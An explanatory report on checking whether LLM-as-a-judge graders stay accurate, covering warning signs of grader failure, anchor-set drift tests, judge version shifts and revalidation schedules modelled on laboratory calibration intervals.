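A grader that fails to solve a task may still grade it correctly if there is a shortcut for checking the answer. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a product of two matrices takes about the same knowledge as calculating it. A grader may also judge a research-level proof correctly after failing to prove the result itself.

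This sign requires some labels, because someone must know that the attempt was wrong. An answer key for the questions is enough, so no expert has to read the new model's outputs. An evaluator who has a key should normally give it to the grader. Without a key, the evaluator can have the grader attempt the question several times and see whether its answers vary, but a grader that makes the same mistake every time will pass this check.

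### Outputs unlike those in the validation set

Evaluators can also compare the new outputs with the ones used in validation by length, format, subject or the number of steps an agent took. A large difference means that they are extrapolating from the validation results, though it doesn't show that the grader is failing.

The type of output affects graders' errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, and all underrated the human code. But no published study seems to have tested whether distance from the validation set predicts where a grader will make errors.

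The closest test is in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), which measured the probability a second model assigned to each word of an answer, without asking that model for a verdict. On MMLU's exam questions, the second model assigned lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty separated right from wrong only 59% of the time. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the second was either much larger than the first or about the same size. A weak grader might assign as low a probability to a strong model's correct but unusual answer as to a wrong one. The most dangerous outputs may not look unusual if their only flaw is a subtle error in otherwise ordinary work.

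### Anchor sets and the sequential test

Sometimes the grader has changed. When a company monitors its chatbot with a judge model, scores may fall because the chatbot got worse or because the provider updated the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes these causes by having the current judge repeatedly regrade an anchor set of old outputs with fixed human scores. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these outputs, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed.

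The difficulty is deciding when a shift is more than chance. Testing repeatedly at the usual 5% level gives many opportunities for a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this common practice raised one in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets against the judge being unchanged. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and after each anchor the new total is

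new total = old total × (1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap))

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier anchors. This version tests whether the judge has become harsher, and a second version reverses the sign to test whether it has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the total stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities and two directions for each, ten bets run at once, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone checks the totals. If the judge becomes harsher by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale and λ is 2, each anchor multiplies the total by about 1.1. Reaching 100 then takes about 50 anchors, or more when the gaps vary.

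Li tried this with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new outputs, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each task.

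A judge that becomes harsher is harder to diagnose because it also sets off the alarm for the chatbot. Li therefore blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows within a set number of outputs. With a window of 300 outputs, this rule correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers after a stricter prompt changed its scoring. The monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output, and the anchors made up less than a third of the system's cost.

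Stable anchor scores rule out a change in the grader, but because anchors are old outputs, they can't show that an unchanged grader fails on new kinds of output. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with a stronger model whose errors the grader often misses. The anchor scores stay the same and the chatbot's scores rise, so neither alarm goes off. If the grader instead rejects the new model's unfamiliar but correct answers, the chatbot's scores fall, and Li's rule attributes the drop to the chatbot rather than the grader.

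### The signs compared

| Sign | What it can detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower specificity on the new model's outputs | The grader misses more of this model's real errors | Expert verdicts on a random sample with enough wrong outputs |
| Missed planted errors | Blind spots for the kinds of error planted | Correct outputs with known errors added |
| Scores near the maximum | Possible failure to separate good from bad | None, but known flawed answers help to interpret it |
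| Verdicts that change with the order | Choices that depend on position | None |
| More disagreement between graders | At least one grader is wrong more often | None |
| The grader's own attempt is wrong | Questions on which its verdicts are less reliable | An answer key for the questions |
| Outputs unlike the validation set | Extrapolation, but not whether the grader fails | None beyond the original validation |
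| Shifted scores on an anchor set | A change in the grader itself | Human scores on a fixed set of outputs |

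## How often to repeat the validation

A grader may produce months of doubtful scores before a warning sign appears, so evaluators also need to check it on a schedule, as laboratories have done with their instruments for decades.

### How laboratories set the interval

ILAC and OIML's *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022) is the Spanish version of a joint guide from the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. It advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or reference method prescribes one, and it recommends calibrating new equipment more often at first. It describes four main ways to adjust an interval:

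- **Staircase.** After each calibration, the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the instrument was comfortably within its permitted error, and shortens it if not. The guide's earlier English edition, *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), gives 80% of the permitted error as an example of "comfortably".
- **Control chart.** The laboratory plots successive calibration results against time, estimates the drift and scatter, and calculates the best interval from them.
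- **Time in use.** The laboratory counts hours of operation instead of months. This suits lamps and thermocouples, which wear out with use.
- **Checks in service.** Users test a few critical properties quickly, perhaps every day, and send the instrument for full calibration only when it fails.

ILAC and OIML rate control charts and checks in service as the most reliable methods. Checks in service also take little effort, but they can't detect faults in properties they don't test.

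Laboratories still need a default interval. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) sets initial intervals of 12 months for balances and 48 months for reference kilograms. A laboratory can extend an interval if its data justify it, but not because it lacks money or has lost competent staff. Writing "as needed" instead of an interval isn't acceptable on its own.

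### What replaces the calendar

Instruments drift with age and use. A grader whose model and instructions stay fixed does not, so the passing of time matters less than these events:

- a new evaluated model
- a rise in the share of outputs the grader accepts
- a new version of the grader
- a change to its prompt or rubric
- a new kind of task

If the grader accepts a larger share of outputs than before, the evaluated models may have improved or the grader may be more lenient with them, and either is a reason to repeat the validation.

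For a grader, the closest equivalent of time in use is the number of new models it has graded since its last validation. The number of outputs doesn't matter in the same way, because grading doesn't degrade the grader. The exception is a grader that developers train their models against, as translation developers did with COMET.

Regrading an anchor set has the same weakness as other in-service checks, since it can't reveal errors that only a new model makes. A control chart works for anchor scores but is much less useful for tracking a grader's accuracy on successive models, because there are few points to plot and no reason to expect accuracy to drift steadily from one model to the next.

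### When the grader changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, which came from machine-learning conference submissions.

| Grader change | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Separation of sound from flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part beyond rerun noise |
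|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, but could be chance | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

The newer version was not generally harsher, and in two of the three cases it was better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Mistral's newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% could have scored higher, so tied proposals filled more than three-quarters of its top 30%. This makes the 59% turnover less informative. Rerunning a single Mistral version also changed about 45% of the list on average. Gemma's update had the largest effect beyond the variation between reruns.

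Although Gemma's average shift was small, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Correcting every score by the average shift would raise the strongest proposals' scores even further.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grading calls before a new version goes into use. Both versions score a set of anchors that includes sound, flawed and ordinary work. The evaluator then asks three questions in order:

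1. Does the new version give more than half of the anchors the same score, or barely separate sound from flawed work? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings differ more than two runs of the same version do? If so, regrade the old outputs or keep the old grader.
3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions? If so, recalibrate the new scores.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the check on two further changes. In the first, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 anchors, a large enough shift to require recalibration under the check. The anchors understated the change, since the shift on the larger pool was 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions there, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. In the second, DeepSeek's larger model was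 more lenient than its smaller one.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families. Zhang and Yang report that only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a robust gain in accuracy.

### Twenty essays to detect a shift, thirty or more to correct it

A larger audit used student essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each of the five version changes in the study shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

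| Grader change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The largest shift was 13% of the scale. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so an evaluator could not have predicted the second shift from the first.

Detecting a shift takes few essays if both versions grade the same ones, because differences in essay quality then cancel out. With 20 essays, a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A shift half as large generally takes four times as many essays to detect.

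The test requires the old version's scores but no human scores. The old version may not be available after an update; during the study, the provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator should therefore store the current grader's scores on the anchors before an update.

Correcting a shift requires human scores. Without correction, the graders' typical error on new essays was 191 points. Subtracting each grader's average bias, estimated from 10 human-scored essays, reduced this to 167. With 30 essays it fell to 162, and with 100 to 160. Ten essays thus gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did, and 30 gave over 90%.

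But most of the error remained. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed with one harsh grader. After correction with 100 essays, the grader still made the wrong decision on 26%. Sunkavalli registered the tests for version shifts in advance but added the 20-essay check and the recalibration experiments later, so the results of these additions are exploratory.

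A correction may also stop working when the prompt or task changes. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the graders' ranking by harshness, while rewording the Portuguese one changed it little. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Mistral version gave nearly every proposal the same score but could still tell good from bad in code reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends retesting a grader against expert labels even after a prompt change meant only to clarify the wording.

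Both studies held the graded work fixed, so they don't show how an unchanged grader will do on a stronger model's outputs.

### What a new evaluated model costs

For a new model, the expensive quantity to estimate is specificity, because it depends only on wrong outputs. The number needed to estimate a specificity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

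For a specificity near 0.7 and a margin of 0.10, that is 81 wrong outputs. Experts who label outputs at random must get through many correct ones to find them:

| Model's accuracy | Outputs to label | Expert hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 | 50 |
| 90% | 810 | 200 |
| 98% | 4,050 | 1,000 |

If the model's accuracy is near 90%, the 810 random labels also estimate it to within about 2 points, without the grader. So estimating specificity this precisely makes sense mainly when the evaluator also needs the grader for something else, such as monitoring the model after release or comparing many versions of it.

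Errors in specificity hardly affect a very accurate model's overall score, so an evaluator who needs only that score can accept a less precise estimate of specificity. The full sample is harder to avoid when a decision depends on the failure rate.

### Labelling more of the doubtful outputs

Experts can find wrong outputs faster by checking outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them wrong, and the grader rejects 700 of the wrong ones. The evaluator puts an output in a doubtful group if the grader rejects it or a second grader disagrees with the first grader's verdict. If this group has 2,000 outputs and 900 of them are wrong, the other 8,000 include 100 wrong outputs.

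Experts label 250 outputs from each group. Each label from the doubtful group then stands for 8 outputs, and each label from the other group for 32. A typical result would be:

| | Found in the sample | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and rejected, doubtful group | 88 | 8 | 704 |
| Wrong but accepted, doubtful group | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Wrong but accepted, other group | 3 | 32 | 96 |

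The estimated specificity is 704 out of 1,000, or 70%. Without the weights it would be 88 out of 116, or 76%, because the sample contains too many of the errors the grader catches. The margin is about 10 points, the same as with random sampling, but the experts have labelled 500 outputs instead of 810.

Labelling only the doubtful group would save work but overestimate specificity at 78%, however many outputs the experts labelled, because it would never include the errors that neither grader suspected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against reviewing only disagreements for the same reason, and recommends a mix of ordinary, flagged and known borderline cases. The estimate from both groups is also sensitive to the three errors found in the other group. If the experts had happened to find six, it would have been 64%.

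The reduction in sample size depends on how many of the errors the doubt signal catches. At 98% accuracy, if the tenth of outputs marked as doubtful contained nine-tenths of the wrong ones, the sample would fall from 4,050 to roughly 2,200. A signal that missed most of the unnoticed errors would reduce the sample only slightly. Li cites a proof that, for estimating an average score, sampling by uncertainty is no better than sampling at a fixed rate when there is enough data. *Metric Match* (2026) instead uses labels from several models to choose a subset that should accurately show how a judge's scores relate to human ones.

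The experts' own mistakes add to the work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a grader's measured error rates for these mistakes, if the experts' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the grader's. Those rates also have to be measured. When a model is very accurate, many of the outputs that experts mark wrong may be right, so a second expert should check those outputs and a sample of the ones marked right.

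### What companies and guidance documents do

Netflix has published an unusually detailed schedule. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe graders that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Every week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new titles. The sample includes explanations that the grader passed at once, passed after revision, and rejected. An alert goes off if the grader's agreement with the majority verdict is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. An alert leads to retuning, and a person must approve the result.

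No alert went off during the five-week trial, so the retuning step has never run in live use. The rule also gets looser when raters disagree more, and it estimates that disagreement from as few as three raters. Still, the weekly reading helped reviewers find a problem that the statistics didn't show. Some explanations passed every required criterion but were confusing, and the team changed its guidelines when such patterns recurred.

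*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which also concerns recommendations, instead describes a check at each major version update. Experts label recent outputs, and the developers retrain the grader if its performance has fallen substantially.

Most academic guidance recommends repeating the validation both after certain changes and on a regular schedule. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for software research, calls for regrading a fixed subset whenever the model version, prompt or output settings change. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend much the same, plus periodic checks, for example every quarter. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* also suggests recalibrating quarterly, repeating the full validation before any update goes into use, and starting a formal review if people override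 more than about 15% of the grader's verdicts. The quarterly interval and the 15% threshold are examples, not experimental results.

The international network of public AI institutes recommended periodic human review in its July 2026 guidance. NIST's rule for laboratory standards is stricter because it requires a documented interval and evidence to justify extending it.

### A schedule for graders

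The following schedule combines these results. The sample sizes assume that the evaluator wants to know specificity to within about 10 points.

| Trigger | Sample | Decision | Tested | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use, or a new kind of task | Labelled outputs from several models, at least 81 of them wrong | Use the grader on this kind of task only, and publish both error rates | Graders' errors differ between tasks | The 10-point margin |
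| Each grading run on a model that a provider can change | 20 to 100 anchors, compared with stored scores | If scores shift, treat the grader as a new version | 20 essays revealed four of five version changes | How small a shift matters |
| New grader version, prompt or rubric | About 50 anchors, graded several times by both versions, then 30 to 100 human scores if needed | Reject the new version, regrade old outputs or recalibrate, then check accuracy against experts | The diagnosis, on a few version changes | The thresholds |
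| New evaluated model | About 500 labels at 90% accuracy, weighted towards doubtful outputs | If specificity holds, keep the grader. If not, estimate accuracy from expert labels or repair the grader | Specificity can fall on stronger models | The permitted fall and the doubt signal |
| Grader's rejection rate falls to half the lowest rate at validation | As for a new model | As for a new model | None | The whole rule |
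| Three months since the last check | Random recent outputs, with about 30 wrong ones | If specificity seems to have fallen, take the full sample | None | The interval |

The last row covers gradual changes that aren't tied to a single event, such as users asking different questions. It doesn't apply to a frozen grader on a fixed benchmark.

Evaluators should also check results separately for each main type of task. In Li's simulation of a chatbot that got slightly worse on one topic, separate tests for each topic detected the decline, while a test on the pooled scores never did. The samples above are too small to estimate specificity precisely for every task type, but they could reveal a severe failure in one.

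A staircase, which would check a grader less often after it does well on several new models, is hard to apply here. A laboratory usually measures an instrument's error with an uncertainty much smaller than the error it permits, but an evaluator with 81 wrong outputs doesn't have that precision. Suppose the evaluator permits specificity to fall from 70% to 60% and, following the 80% example, lengthens the interval if the measured fall is under 8 points. A grader that had fallen the full 10 points would still get a longer interval about a third of the time. Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take about 500 wrong outputs, or 5,000 random labels for a model that is 90% accurate.

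Even without a staircase, the schedule takes many expert hours for strong models. If the models are 90% accurate, validating five new ones a year would take about 2,500 labels, or 625 expert hours at 15 minutes per label. If they are 98% accurate, it would take about 11,000 labels and 2,750 hours, even with the good doubt signal described above. An evaluator without that much expert time could reserve the full sample for models whose failure rate will decide something important. For the others, a smaller random sample can support an overall score, but not a claim about how many of the model's errors the grader misses.
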